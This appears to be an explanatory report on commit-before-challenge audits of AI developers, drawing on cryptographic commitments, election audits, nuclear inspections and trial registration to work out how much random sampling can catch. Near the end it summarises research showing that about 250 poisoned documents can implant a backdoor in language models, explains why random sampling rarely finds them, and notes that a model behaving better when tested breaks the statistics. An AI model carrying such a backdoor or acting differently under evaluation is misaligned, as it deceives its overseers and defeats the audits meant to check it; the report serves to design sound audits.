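# Commit-before-challenge audits of AI developers

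## What is a commit-before-challenge audit, and why does the order matter?

A commit-before-challenge audit is a way to check the claims of an organisation whose records outsiders cannot read in full. The organisation first publishes a short value that fixes the contents of its records. An auditor chooses which records to inspect only after that value is published. For an AI developer, the records may be test results, training data or the model itself, and the developer has commercial or security reasons to keep most of these private. The method comes from 1980s cryptography research on how one party can convince another that does not trust it.

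Suppose a lab has run 1,000 tests in which someone asks its model for help with something harmful. The lab keeps a transcript of each test, scores each one as "refused" or "complied", and reports a refusal rate. Fifty of the scores are wrong, all in the lab's favour. An auditor has time to read 20 transcripts and compare them with their scores.

If the lab learns which 20 transcripts the auditor will check before it hands anything over, it only has to correct the wrong scores among those 20. On average, that is one of the 50. The lab corrects it, leaves the other 49 alone and passes, and its refusal rate hardly changes. Now suppose the lab must first commit to all 1,000 transcripts and scores, and the auditor then draws 20 at random. The auditor still reads only 20 transcripts, but there is about a 65 percent chance that the sample includes at least one wrong score, and the lab can no longer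 correct it.

### Fixing a record without showing it

The lab can commit to its records without handing them over by using a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and a file that differs by one comma gives an unrelated one. According to *Hash function*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, approved functions are meant to be one-way, so that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output. They are also meant to be collision-resistant, so that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output.

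A commitment is a short value, usually a hash, that somebody publishes to fix a file's contents without revealing them. To open it, they reveal the file so that others can hash it and compare the results. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) requires a commitment to be binding, meaning that its maker cannot feasibly open it to two different contents, and hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the content. *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (Brassard, Chaum and Crepeau, 1988) illustrates both properties with a prover, Peggy, and a sceptic, Vic. Peggy writes a 0 or a 1 on the floor and covers it with opaque tape before she lets Vic into the room. Vic cannot read the digit, and Peggy can no longer change it. She opens the commitment by letting him strip off the tape.

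With a hash, binding follows from collision resistance, but hiding takes an extra step. If a file contains only "refused" or "complied", anyone can hash both words and see which result matches the published value. To prevent this, the lab adds a salt, a string of random data, to the file before hashing and reveals the salt only when it opens the commitment. A guesser would then have to guess the salt as well, which is infeasible if the salt is long.

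A single hash of all 1,000 transcripts would commit the lab to them, but the auditor would need the complete file to check it. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, also commits the lab to all the transcripts through one value, but it lets the auditor check each one without seeing the rest. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify such a tree in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* for public logs of the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites.

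Suppose the lab has four records. It hashes each one together with its own salt to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together to get g, and c and d together to get h. Finally, it hashes g and h together to get k, the root of the tree, and publishes only k. When the auditor asks for the fourth record, the lab provides that record and its salt, plus the hashes c and g. The auditor hashes the record with its salt to get d, hashes c and d together to get h, hashes g and h together to get k, and compares the result with the published root. If the lab had changed even one character of the record after publishing k, the auditor would get a different d, and therefore a different h and k. The auditor does not need to see the other three records to make this check.

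Laurie and colleagues put one prefix in front of a record and a different one in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record. In the example, the auditor now holds c, the hash of a record that the lab has not opened. This is harmless for website certificates, which are public anyway, but it could do harm with test transcripts, so every record needs its own salt. Openings stay small as the tree grows. With 1,000 records, an opening takes at most ten extra hashes, or 320 bytes with SHA-256.

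### Five steps, and where they come from

This kind of audit has five steps. First, the lab makes a claim, in this case that its model refused in a stated share of 1,000 tests and that each score follows from a published scoring rule. Second, the lab publishes a commitment to the transcripts and scores. Third, the auditor issues a challenge by choosing what the lab must open, rerun or submit to a test. Fourth, the lab responds, here by opening the 20 records. Fifth, the auditor checks those records against the root and the scoring rule and gives a verdict.

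The three middle steps are a standard form in cryptography. Laur (2010), in *Sigma Protocols*, describes a three-move protocol in which the prover sends a commitment, the verifier sends a challenge that varies, and the prover has to give a consistent response. The idea grew out of interactive proofs, introduced by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. They contrasted a proof written in a book with one explained in class, where listeners may interrupt the lecturer with questions. A book has to answer every possible question in advance, but in class a few questions are enough if the lecturer could not predict them. The verifier in their model does not need to trust the prover, or even know who it is, as long as it trusts the randomness of its own coin tosses.

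Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson describe a version with locked boxes in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, which first appeared in 1986. A prover wants to show, without revealing her colouring, that she can colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. She shuffles the names of the colours at random, puts each point's colour in a numbered box, locks the boxes and sends them to the verifier. The verifier then picks one link at random. The prover sends the keys for the two boxes at its ends, and the verifier checks that they hold different colours. If the keys do not fit or the colours match, the verifier rejects.

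If no valid colouring exists, at least one link must be bad, so each round has at least a 1 percent chance of exposing a cheat in a network with 100 links. Passing one round is weak evidence, so the two repeat the procedure with fresh boxes and a fresh shuffle. Goldreich and colleagues prescribe a number of rounds equal to the square of the number of links, which leaves a cheat with a negligible chance of going undetected.

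The protocol works only if the prover locks the boxes before the link is chosen. A prover who knew the link in advance could put two different colours in the boxes it joins and anything in the rest, and she would pass without having a valid colouring. Goldreich and colleagues use this fact to show that their protocol reveals nothing about the colouring. They construct a program that guesses the link, fills the boxes to match, and discards the rounds in which it guessed wrong. This produces a record that no efficient test can distinguish from a real one. A record of challenges and correct answers is therefore evidence only to someone who knows that the boxes were locked before the link was chosen.

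The protocol of Brassard and colleagues depends on the same thing. Peggy commits to a scrambled version of a logical puzzle, and Vic may then ask her either to show that she scrambled it honestly or to show the part that contains a solution. If she has no solution, she can prepare for one request but not both, so Vic catches her at least half the time. After 20 rounds, her chance of getting away with it is below one in a million. Brassard and colleagues attach the condition that she cannot predict the challenges.

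An audit of a lab's records is weaker than these protocols in one respect. Peggy makes a new commitment for every round and can play as many rounds as Vic likes, but the lab commits only once, to a fixed set of records. The auditor's chance of catching a bad record therefore depends on how many records are bad and how many the auditor opens.

Designers of AI audits cannot be relied on to get the order right. Luck and colleagues studied schemes in which a company proves to an auditor that its private model is accurate or fair. In their main example, an insurer uses a model to approve or deny claims. In the flawed version of the audit, the auditor sends over the test data, the insurer commits to a model, and the insurer then proves, without revealing the model, that it does well on those data. The cryptography works as intended, in that the insurer cannot swap the model afterwards and the proof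 is correct. But because the insurer saw the data before it committed, it could prepare a model to suit them. In one of the experiments, a model scored over 99 percent on the test data and under 30 percent on fresh data of the same kind.

Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found that six were at least partly open to this. Many of the papers did not state when the company sees the data. Most of the experiments used decision trees, which are far simpler than language models, and the results for neural networks are preliminary. But the reasoning applies to any type of model, because an auditor can learn about a model's general behaviour from its score on a sample only if the sample is independent of the model. The fix, which Luck and colleagues call "commit-sample-prove", is to draw the test data after the company has committed.

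### What has to hold

The claim must be precise enough for evidence to show that it is false. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can support or undermine. Some of the developer statements it lists are too vague to audit. For example, no transcript could contradict a developer's claim that it will act broadly in line with society's interests. "The model refused in 970 of these 1,000 tests, under this scoring rule" is a much smaller claim, and one wrongly scored transcript counts against it.

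The lab must make only one commitment, and it must be dated. A hash carries no date, so somebody other than the lab has to be able to show that it existed before the challenge. The lab can print it in a newspaper or enter it in a public log, or the auditor can sign it on receipt. Ensuring that there is only one commitment is harder. A lab that has quietly published a dozen roots, each for a different version of its records, can wait for the challenge and open whichever version answers it best. It could also show one root to an auditor and another to a regulator. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own system: a dishonest log can show different clients inconsistent views of itself, so they treat each log as a party that users have to trust. Everyone involved needs to see the same root, and the lab must not be allowed to withdraw it and start again once the challenge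 is known.

The challenge must be unpredictable. An auditor who always opens the first 20 records, or who reuses last year's test questions, has in effect issued the challenge before the commitment. Binding stops the lab from changing its records after the challenge, but it doesn't stop the lab from preparing for a predictable challenge before it commits.

A failed check must also have a consequence, and so must a missing answer. In the box protocol, a prover who cannot produce a key that fits loses, as does one whose colours match. If an auditor accepts a lab's claim that transcript 613 is missing, the lab can withhold any other transcript by making the same claim. The consequences of a failure have to come from outside the cryptography. Certificate logs let an affected site notice a bad certificate, but they do not prevent anyone from issuing one. The site can then press to have the certificate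 revoked or its issuer removed from the lists that browsers trust. Laurie and colleagues expect browsers eventually to refuse certificates that appear in no log, which would give issuers a strong reason to take part. AI developers face no comparable penalty unless a regulator, a customer or a contract imposes one.

### An unchanged record and a true one

A commitment proves that a file hasn't changed since the commitment was made, but not that its contents are true. In the toy case, the lab left 50 wrong scores next to accurate transcripts, and an auditor who read both could see the mismatch. A more determined lab would have rewritten those 50 transcripts before hashing, so that each showed a refusal. The root would then bind the lab to 1,000 records that are consistent with each other, and every opening would succeed.

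The model-certification schemes have the same gap. In some of the attacks that Luck and colleagues describe, the company trains its model exactly as it says it did and can prove it. The deception is in the company's choice of training data, which the proof does not cover.

A commitment can show that a record is unchanged, but to check that the record is true, the auditor needs a challenge that involves something the lab did not write. The auditor can have the committed model rerun on the recorded inputs to see whether it gives the recorded answers, which is called replay, or test it on new questions. A rerun is much more likely to expose a forged transcript than reading it, however closely. Neither check helps with a test that the lab ran but never recorded, because a commitment covers only what somebody put into it.

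The commitment is useful even when the records are false, because it forces the lab to settle on one version of events before it knows what anyone will ask. If a leaked document, a former employee or a rerun later contradicts that version, the dated commitment prevents the lab from claiming that the record always read differently.

The "commitments" in company policies and international declarations are promises about what a lab will do, and the lab can break them. Brundage and colleagues note that developers' ethics principles are non-binding, and that outsiders often can't easily tell whether developers follow them. A cryptographic commitment instead fixes content that already exists, so the lab can't alter it unnoticed. A lab can combine a promise with a cryptographic commitment to a limited extent. If it promises not to release a model above some risk threshold, it can publish a hash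 of the promise's full text, including the threshold. Others could then detect any later change to the wording, but the hash would not ensure that the lab keeps its promise.

### How long the hash functions will last

Binding would fail if hash functions failed, and AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two main results by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. One is an attack on HAWK, a candidate digital signature scheme, that cut the expected work of recovering a key of the smallest size from 2^64 to 2^38. The other is an attack on a version of the AES cipher shortened from 10 rounds to 7, and it is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. Neither result affects systems in use or targets a hash function.

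Anthropic reports much less progress against hash functions, with improvements of under tenfold to attacks on SHA-1 and on Poseidon, which is popular in zero-knowledge proofs. SHA-1 was already unfit for commitments because researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017. Anthropic names no result against SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, or against its successor SHA-3. Finding a collision in SHA-256 by brute force takes about 2^128 attempts, and a tenfold improvement would only reduce that to about 2^125. Commitments made with SHA-256 are safe on this evidence, but that could change. By Anthropic's account, models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed within a single year.

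Future attacks threaten a commitment's hiding more than its binding. To cheat with a collision, a lab needs both files before it publishes the hash, so a method for finding collisions discovered in 2030 would not let it swap the file behind a 2026 commitment. It would have to find a second file that matches a hash already fixed, which is far harder and which nobody has done in practice even for SHA-1. Hiding is more exposed because anyone who wants to read the content can work on the published value for decades. Brassard and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 1988, between schemes that a cheat must break while the protocol is running and schemes that a snooper can attack at leisure afterwards. For a lab whose records must stay open to audit for many years, the practical answer is to use long salts and, while the old hash function is still sound, to hash the records again together with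 the old commitment using a newer function.

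## Where has the pattern been used before, and how well has it worked?

Elections, nuclear inspections and medical research already have ways to make the audited party commit to its account before it knows what the check will be or what the result will be. Elections follow the five steps most closely and have the clearest numbers.

### Voting machines that cannot predict a test

Some electronic voting systems encrypt each ballot so that officials can publish all the ballots without revealing anyone's vote. But a voter cannot read an encrypted ballot to see whether the machine recorded her choice. *Ballot Casting Assurance via Voter-Initiated Poll Station Auditing* (Benaloh, 2007) describes a way to check, which election researchers call the Benaloh challenge.

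The voter makes her choices on the screen. The machine encrypts them and commits to the encrypted ballot by printing it, or a hash of it, on a receipt that she cannot yet see. It asks whether she wants to cast the vote only after it has printed this commitment, and her answer is the challenge. If she says yes, the machine signs the encrypted ballot and she takes it to a poll worker. If she says no, the machine has to print the choices it encrypted and the random data it used, so that anyone can repeat the encryption and compare the result with the receipt. She then fills in a new ballot.

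A few challenges protect many votes, because a cheating machine cannot predict which ballots will be challenged. If voters challenge 1 percent of ballots at random, a machine that alters 300 of them has about a 5 percent chance of escaping detection, and one that alters 500 has less than a 1 percent chance. These figures do not depend on the size of the election. A few hundred altered votes could still decide a small contest, but Benaloh sees virtually no chance of changing the outcome of an election with 100 million ballots undetected.

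The machine must be unable to predict which voters will challenge it. Benaloh warns that even a statistical advantage in predicting this would call the election into question, so the machine must never have access to the voter's identity. The voter's decision whether to challenge must also not depend on the commitment. Benaloh hides the receipt until the voter has decided, because a vote buyer could otherwise dictate the decision based on what the machine had printed. Finally, some voters must actually challenge their ballots. Benaloh concludes that if nobody does, there is no reason to have any faith in the tally.

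### Paper ballots and public dice

A risk-limiting audit checks a whole vote count instead of a single machine. Auditors read randomly chosen paper ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until they have counted every ballot. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong, whatever the cause of the error.

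Colorado was the first US state to require these audits, and Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) sets out the timetable. On the tenth day after the election, each county finishes counting and exports a file containing the machine's reading of every ballot card. It checks that the number of entries matches the number of cards in its ballot manifest, an inventory of which cards are in which box. The county must keep this manifest independently of the voting system. It then hashes both files and uploads them, with their hashes, by 2 p.m. Three days later, at a public meeting, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die to produce a number of at least 20 digits. The state feeds this number into a published algorithm that picks the cards to audit, and posts the list the same day. In each county, auditors from different parties take the chosen cards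 from sealed boxes and record the votes on them, and the state compares these votes with the machine's readings.

The number of ballots to check depends mainly on the diluted margin, m, which is the smallest winning margin in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. At a 10 percent risk limit, Lindeman and Stark let the audit stop after 4.8/m ballots if none of them shows a discrepancy. For a diluted margin of 2 percent, that is 240 ballots.

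UC Berkeley's *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* derives the rule. One misread ballot can inflate the margin by at most two votes, which happens when the machine gives the loser's vote to the winner. If the machine count shows the wrong candidate winning by 2 percent, the machine must have misread at least 1 percent of the ballots. The chance that 240 random draws miss all of the misread ballots is 0.99^240, or about 9 percent. About 230 draws would bring the chance down to 10 percent, but the rule includes a padding factor of 1.039 so that a single two-vote error in the sample does not force a full hand count. For a margin m, the general formula is roughly 2 × 1.039 × ln(10)/m, or about 4.8/m.

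Errors in the winner's favour make the audit longer. At a 2 percent margin, each one-vote error adds 70 ballots to the required sample, and each two-vote error adds 350. A formula sets these increases, so nobody has to decide whether an error is serious enough to justify more work.

The audit is this short only because the county has committed to a reading of every ballot. Without those readings, auditors can only check whether a sample of ballots favours the reported winner. For a winner with 52 percent of the vote, Lindeman and Stark expect that method to take 3,860 ballots, while the comparison rule needs 120. Checking ballots in large batches also takes more work. Georgia's 2022 audit tabulated more than 231,000 cards, and Stark (2023) calculates that sampling individual cards would have required about 1,300. A lab that commits to a score for every transcript, and not just to an overall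 refusal rate, likewise lets its auditor use a smaller sample.

In Larimer County's audit of the November 2024 election, auditors examined 131 of 458,224 ballot cards, about one in 3,500, with a risk limit of 3 percent. According to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Larimer County Audit Report* (2024), the county had the same number of machine readings as ballot cards in its manifest. The auditors found no discrepancies in the audited contests and one in a contest outside the audit.

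The risk limit would not have covered that other contest. Verified Voting, a US group that works on election technology, notes that the limit applies only to the "target contests" that the state selects. The state publishes its selection by the Friday after the election, a week before the counties upload their files. Colorado correctly waits until the counties have fixed their records before drawing the ballot cards, but it announces the contests too early, so the counties know which contests the audit will cover before they fix their records.

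Colorado has held risk-limiting audits in every election since 2017, and Colorado Secretary of State (2025) reports that none has found a discrepancy caused by a malfunctioning voting system. CPR News' *Colorado ballot counting machines tallied votes accurately, post-election risk-limiting audit* (2022) reports that none had led to a full recount by then. This is good evidence that Colorado's machines count accurately. But the audits have apparently never been run on an election with a wrong outcome, so confidence that they would catch one rests on the mathematics behind them.

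The statistical guarantee holds only if the paper ballots are complete and intact. Lindeman and Stark say that without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots, an audit "might be mere theater". In 2020, a statewide hand count in Georgia turned up several thousand uncounted ballots. A random sample of any size from a list of counted ballots would not have found them. In *Fight to Vote*, an article on the website of the journalist Bill Moyers, Stark calls the hand count closer to a ballot inventory check than to a risk-limiting audit.

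### Nuclear declarations and surprise inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civil nuclear plants do not divert uranium to weapons. When inspections are scheduled, a plant's operator knows when its records have to be right. Under short-notice random inspections, the operator declares its material every day in a "mailbox", such as a tamper-resistant computer, before it knows whether inspectors will come. It must also keep the material on site for an agreed time. Inspectors arrive at random, open the mailbox and check the uranium itself against that day's entries.

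*Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification*, a report by the IAEA and the fuel manufacturer Westinghouse, describes a six-month trial at a Westinghouse fuel plant in South Carolina. Staff made daily declarations about incoming uranium cylinders and finished fuel assemblies, and inspectors came eight times to verify the declarations. The trial showed that a large working plant could operate under the system. It was not designed to test whether inspectors would catch an operator who lied.

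*Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) estimates how many random inspections a uranium enrichment plant would need to meet the IAEA's detection goal. For low-enriched uranium, the goal is a 50 percent chance of detecting, within a year, the diversion of material containing 75 kg of uranium-235. In the paper's example, an operator has understated the plant's capacity by 20 percent and uses the hidden capacity to enrich undeclared uranium. Producing that much takes 19 days, which the operator can choose from the 351 days in the year when it is not expecting the annual stocktaking. One random inspection therefore has a 19 in 351 chance, about 5 percent, of falling on a day when the undeclared cylinders are connected. Twelve inspections give slightly less than a 50 percent chance of detection, and thirteen give slightly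 more.

This standard is far weaker than Colorado's, where a 3 percent risk limit means at least a 97 percent chance of correcting a wrong outcome. Inspections are expensive, but with fewer of them the operator must hold material for longer. Boyer and colleagues calculate that for routine checks of declared material, six inspections a year would require the operator to hold each cylinder for 32 days, while 18 would cut this to 11 days. An AI developer would face a similar trade-off if it had to keep old models and logs available for replay.

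The system also depends on the state letting inspectors in, however sound the procedure for choosing what to inspect. After military attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025, the IAEA (2025) reported that its Director General had told Iran that restarting safeguards activities there was "indispensable and urgent".

### Cryptography for disarmament

Weapons are harder to inspect than civil plants because the declaration is a military secret. In talks on dismantling North Korea's nuclear weapons, the United States wanted a complete list of sites, and North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used to choose targets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that North Korea commit to the whole list at the start and reveal it one site at a time.

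Their escrow is a Merkle tree with an entry for every point on a map grid. At a resolution of one minute of latitude and longitude, the grid has 151,200 points, and they expect 100 to 200 of them to be nuclear sites. Each entry commits North Korea either to details of a site or to the statement that nothing is there. It also includes a random number from an outside party, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving it. Before an inspection, North Korea reveals the contents of one entry, and inspectors visit the site to check whether it matches.

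Philippe and colleagues say that selecting sites at random would increase American confidence, but they accept that North Korea may prefer to set the order itself and begin with sites already known. Letting North Korea set the order would make the scheme easier to negotiate, but it would also weaken the evidence, because the accuracy of the entries it chose would reveal little about the others.

One successor to the proposal is UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute. It describes how a state could show that it is keeping to a limit on deployed missiles, even without a treaty partner. The state would lodge a cryptographically protected declaration. Public random numbers would then select silos for the state to show empty, and satellites would photograph them.

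Inspectors at a weapons site need to know that an object is a real warhead, but its owner will not let them measure it in a way that reveals the design. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes comparing the object with a reference warhead by passing neutrons through both. The owner first secretly loads two sets of detectors with the negative of the reference warhead's image. The inspector then chooses at random which set goes with which object. If the objects are identical, each image cancels its negative and the inspector learns nothing about the design.

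The host makes a physical commitment by loading the detectors, and the inspector then challenges it by choosing which set to use on which warhead. A host with a fake warhead could load one set to suit the fake, but there is an even chance that the inspector will use that set on the reference warhead, where it will not match. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

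The original evidence came from computer simulations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) then showed in the laboratory that neutron detectors can confirm that two objects are identical without revealing their shape or composition. The inspector still needs another reason to believe that the reference warhead is genuine, because two identical fakes would also pass.

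### Why undeclared sites escape

All these methods select from what the state has declared, so they can't select anything it leaves out. A mailbox covers only the plant that has one, and the warhead test covers only the objects that the host brings to it. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "warhead passport" for tracking warheads without intrusive inspections, but it has the same limit, because a state could keep a warhead that has no passport.

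The escrow goes further than the others, because North Korea would have to make a claim about every point on the map. If the United States suspected a hidden site, it could demand to see the entry for those coordinates. An entry that declared the site would lead to an ordinary inspection later, and one that declared the point empty would lead to a special inspection. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk would give North Korea a reason to declare everything from the start. But the United States would need to know where to look. If North Korea had hidden one site among the roughly 151,000 points it declared empty, inspectors who visited 100 of those points at random would have about a one in 1,500 chance of finding it. Detection would depend on satellites and intelligence, as it would for undeclared AI computation.

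Undeclared activity is easier to find inside a declared plant, because inspectors already know which building to enter. The safeguards approach used at enrichment plants since 1983 included unannounced access, mainly to detect the production of highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more). It had no specific measure to detect undeclared uranium fed into the plant or the low-enriched uranium made from it. Boyer and colleagues propose closing this gap with random inspections and cameras at the points where uranium enters and leaves the process.

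### Clinical trials that name their outcome in advance

Clinical trials apply the same principle without cryptography or random draws. A trial may measure dozens of things, and a few may look favourable by chance, so researchers who choose the headline measure after seeing the data have a good chance of reporting a success. Registration is meant to prevent this by having investigators enter their primary outcome, the measure on which they will judge the treatment, in a time-stamped public register. The data then serve as the challenge, since nobody knows in advance which measure will look favourable.

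*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked for the effect of this change. It covered all 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012 and that met the paper's criteria. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only 2 (8 percent) did. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, were in the register before publication.

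The best evidence that registration mattered comes from the later group, in which 12 of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, the share of trials reporting success might have been similar to the share before 2000.

Other factors could also explain the decline. Kaplan and Irvin could discount some of them. For example, the two groups of trials used placebos about equally often, and industry involvement should have pushed results towards success. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. Because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, Kaplan and Irvin could not separate the effect of registration from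 the effects of anything else that changed around 2000, and they do not claim that registration caused the decline.

The timing of registration also weakens the case. The study recorded whether a trial was registered before publication, which is a looser test than registration before the first patient enrolled. Its table shows that 12 of the 25 later trials began before 1997, the year of the law that created the register. Those investigators must have registered their trials after starting them, and possibly after seeing some data.

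Later research shows that registration does not stop researchers from switching outcomes. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published in a six-week period in 2015. It compared the outcomes in each of the 67 reports with those in the protocol or register entry from before the trial. Changes that a report declared did not count as errors, but 58 of the 67 trials still had discrepancies that called for a correction. The trial researchers correctly reported 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones, and they added 365 undeclared new outcomes.

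Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the changes misled anyone, so the 58 trials can't be counted as cases of deception. They sent the journals a correction letter for each trial, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, and *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. All five journals had endorsed the reporting standard that the trials breached. Anyone could find the switches in the register, but each trial took between one and seven hours to check, and the editors who could have insisted on corrections often did not. Preregistered AI evaluations would likewise need somebody to compare the results with the plan and somebody with the power to act on a mismatch.

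### What AI development lacks

These systems work best where auditors can check the record against something the audited party did not write. Colorado's auditors have paper ballots that voters marked, and IAEA inspectors can weigh a cylinder. Auditors of an AI developer lack such an independent check, because the developer's own computers produce both the transcript and the score. Replay provides part of that check, but it cannot show who used the model in the past or for what purpose.

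An audit also requires an inventory. A county can count the ballot cards in its boxes and compare the total with its file, and a nuclear inspector can count cylinders. There is no established way to count an AI developer's training runs and tests, which leave no physical object behind and whose records the developer can delete.

The parties also have to agree on what counts as an error. Colorado has a written guide to interpreting voters' marks and a procedure for auditors who cannot agree. A transcript in which a model gives vague or partial help with a dangerous request is harder to classify than most ballots, so a developer can dispute an alleged error more plausibly than a county can.

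The cases differ most in what follows a failed check. In Colorado, errors automatically enlarge the sample, up to a full hand count that replaces the reported result. Medical journals had no such rule, and they left uncorrected most of the errors that Goldacre and colleagues reported to them. AI developers can already publish hashes and accept random challenges with little effort. But an auditor who finds a wrong score among 20 transcripts has no right to see the other 980 unless a law or a contract grants it.

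## How should the challenge be drawn, and how much will it catch?

An auditor who opens only some of the committed records may miss the bad ones. The chance of that depends on how many records the lab committed to (N), how many are bad (k) and how many the auditor opens (s). If the auditor draws at random, and the lab can neither predict nor influence the draw, the chance can be calculated by simple counting.

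### The detection formula

Write C(N, s) for the number of different sets of s records that an auditor could pick from N. Of these sets, C(N−k, s) contain no bad record. A random draw gives every set the same chance, so the auditor misses all the bad records with probability C(N−k, s)/C(N, s) and catches at least one with probability

P = 1 − C(N−k, s) / C(N, s)

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which proposes a way to audit outsourced training, works through an example in which the auditor opens 10 of 200 records. With a single bad record, P, the chance of opening at least one bad record, is 10/200, or 5 percent. With five, the first has a 190 in 200 chance of staying closed. If it does, the second has a 189 in 199 chance of staying closed too, and so on for the other three. Multiplying the five fractions gives a 0.772 chance that all five stay closed, so P is 22.8 percent. With ten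 bad records, P is 40.9 percent, so this auditor would more often than not miss tampering that affected 5 percent of the records.

When N is much larger than s, taking out a few records hardly changes the odds for the next draw. Each draw then misses with probability of about 1 − k/N, so P is approximately 1 − (1 − k/N)^s. If 1 percent of the records are bad, a 95 percent chance of detection requires 0.99^s to be at most 0.05, so s must be at least 299.

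The table gives the number of random draws needed for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one bad record.

| Records committed | Draws if 1 percent are bad | Draws if exactly 10 are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 155 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 258 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2,588 |
| 1,000,000 | 299 | about 259,000 |

If a fixed share of the records is bad, the required sample never exceeds 299, however many records there are. This is why election audits can be small. If the number of bad records is fixed instead, the required sample grows in proportion to the total number of records.

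In the formula, k includes only records that the auditor's check would reject, so a forged transcript that reads well counts only if the auditor uses replay. If 1 percent of a very large set is bad, an auditor that recognises only half of the bad records it opens needs 598 draws instead of 299.

### When 250 bad documents are enough

A small, fixed number of bad records can do harm even in a large training set. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular signal. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents could implant a simple backdoor in models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the malicious documents made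 up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text. Anthropic, which collaborated on the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cautioned that the backdoor was low-stakes and that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

Suppose a lab commits to a training set of a billion documents, 250 of which are malicious. An auditor who opens 10,000 of them at random has about a 0.25 percent chance of finding a malicious one. A 95 percent chance would take about 12 million draws. At a minute per document, that is roughly 100 years of full-time work for one person, who would also have to recognise a malicious document on sight. If a smaller training set also contained 250 malicious documents, the auditor would need fewer draws but would still have to open about 1.2 percent of the set.

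Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose its documents before the defender inspects the data. A commitment gives an auditor the same advantage over a lab, but random draws are unlikely to find bad records when they are this rare. A program that scans every document would work better, although it would find only the kinds of document it was written to detect. The poisoner may also be an outsider who put the documents on the web. In that case, the model could have a backdoor even if the lab's commitment was complete and honest.

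Random sampling therefore suits claims that would be false only if a substantial share of records were bad, such as claims about a refusal rate or the proportion of licensed text in a dataset. It is nearly useless for checking that a large dataset contains no malicious documents.

### What a clean sample rules out

An auditor usually doesn't know k, and often finds nothing wrong. The auditor can then calculate the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced a clean result. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, all n succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, meaning that if the true rate were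 higher, a clean run would happen less than 5 percent of the time.

For the 20 transcripts in the earlier example, the rule gives an upper bound of 15 percent. The exact formula for 20 draws from 1,000 gives a little under 14 percent, or about 138 wrong scores. A lab that reported 970 refusals, and whose auditor found no errors in 20 transcripts, could have had as few as about 832 if every error was in its favour. If the auditor found no errors in 300 transcripts, the rule's bound would fall to 1 percent.

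The same rule limits what new tests of a model can show. After 3,000 trials without a harmful answer, the failure rate could still be 0.1 percent, which would mean 1,000 harmful answers a day for a model that handles a million similar requests a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need three million trials without a harmful answer. The trials also have to be independent and resemble the requests the model receives in use. Three hundred rewordings of one question provide far less evidence than 300 independent trials, and if a model behaves better when it is being tested, the bound doesn't apply to its behavior in use.

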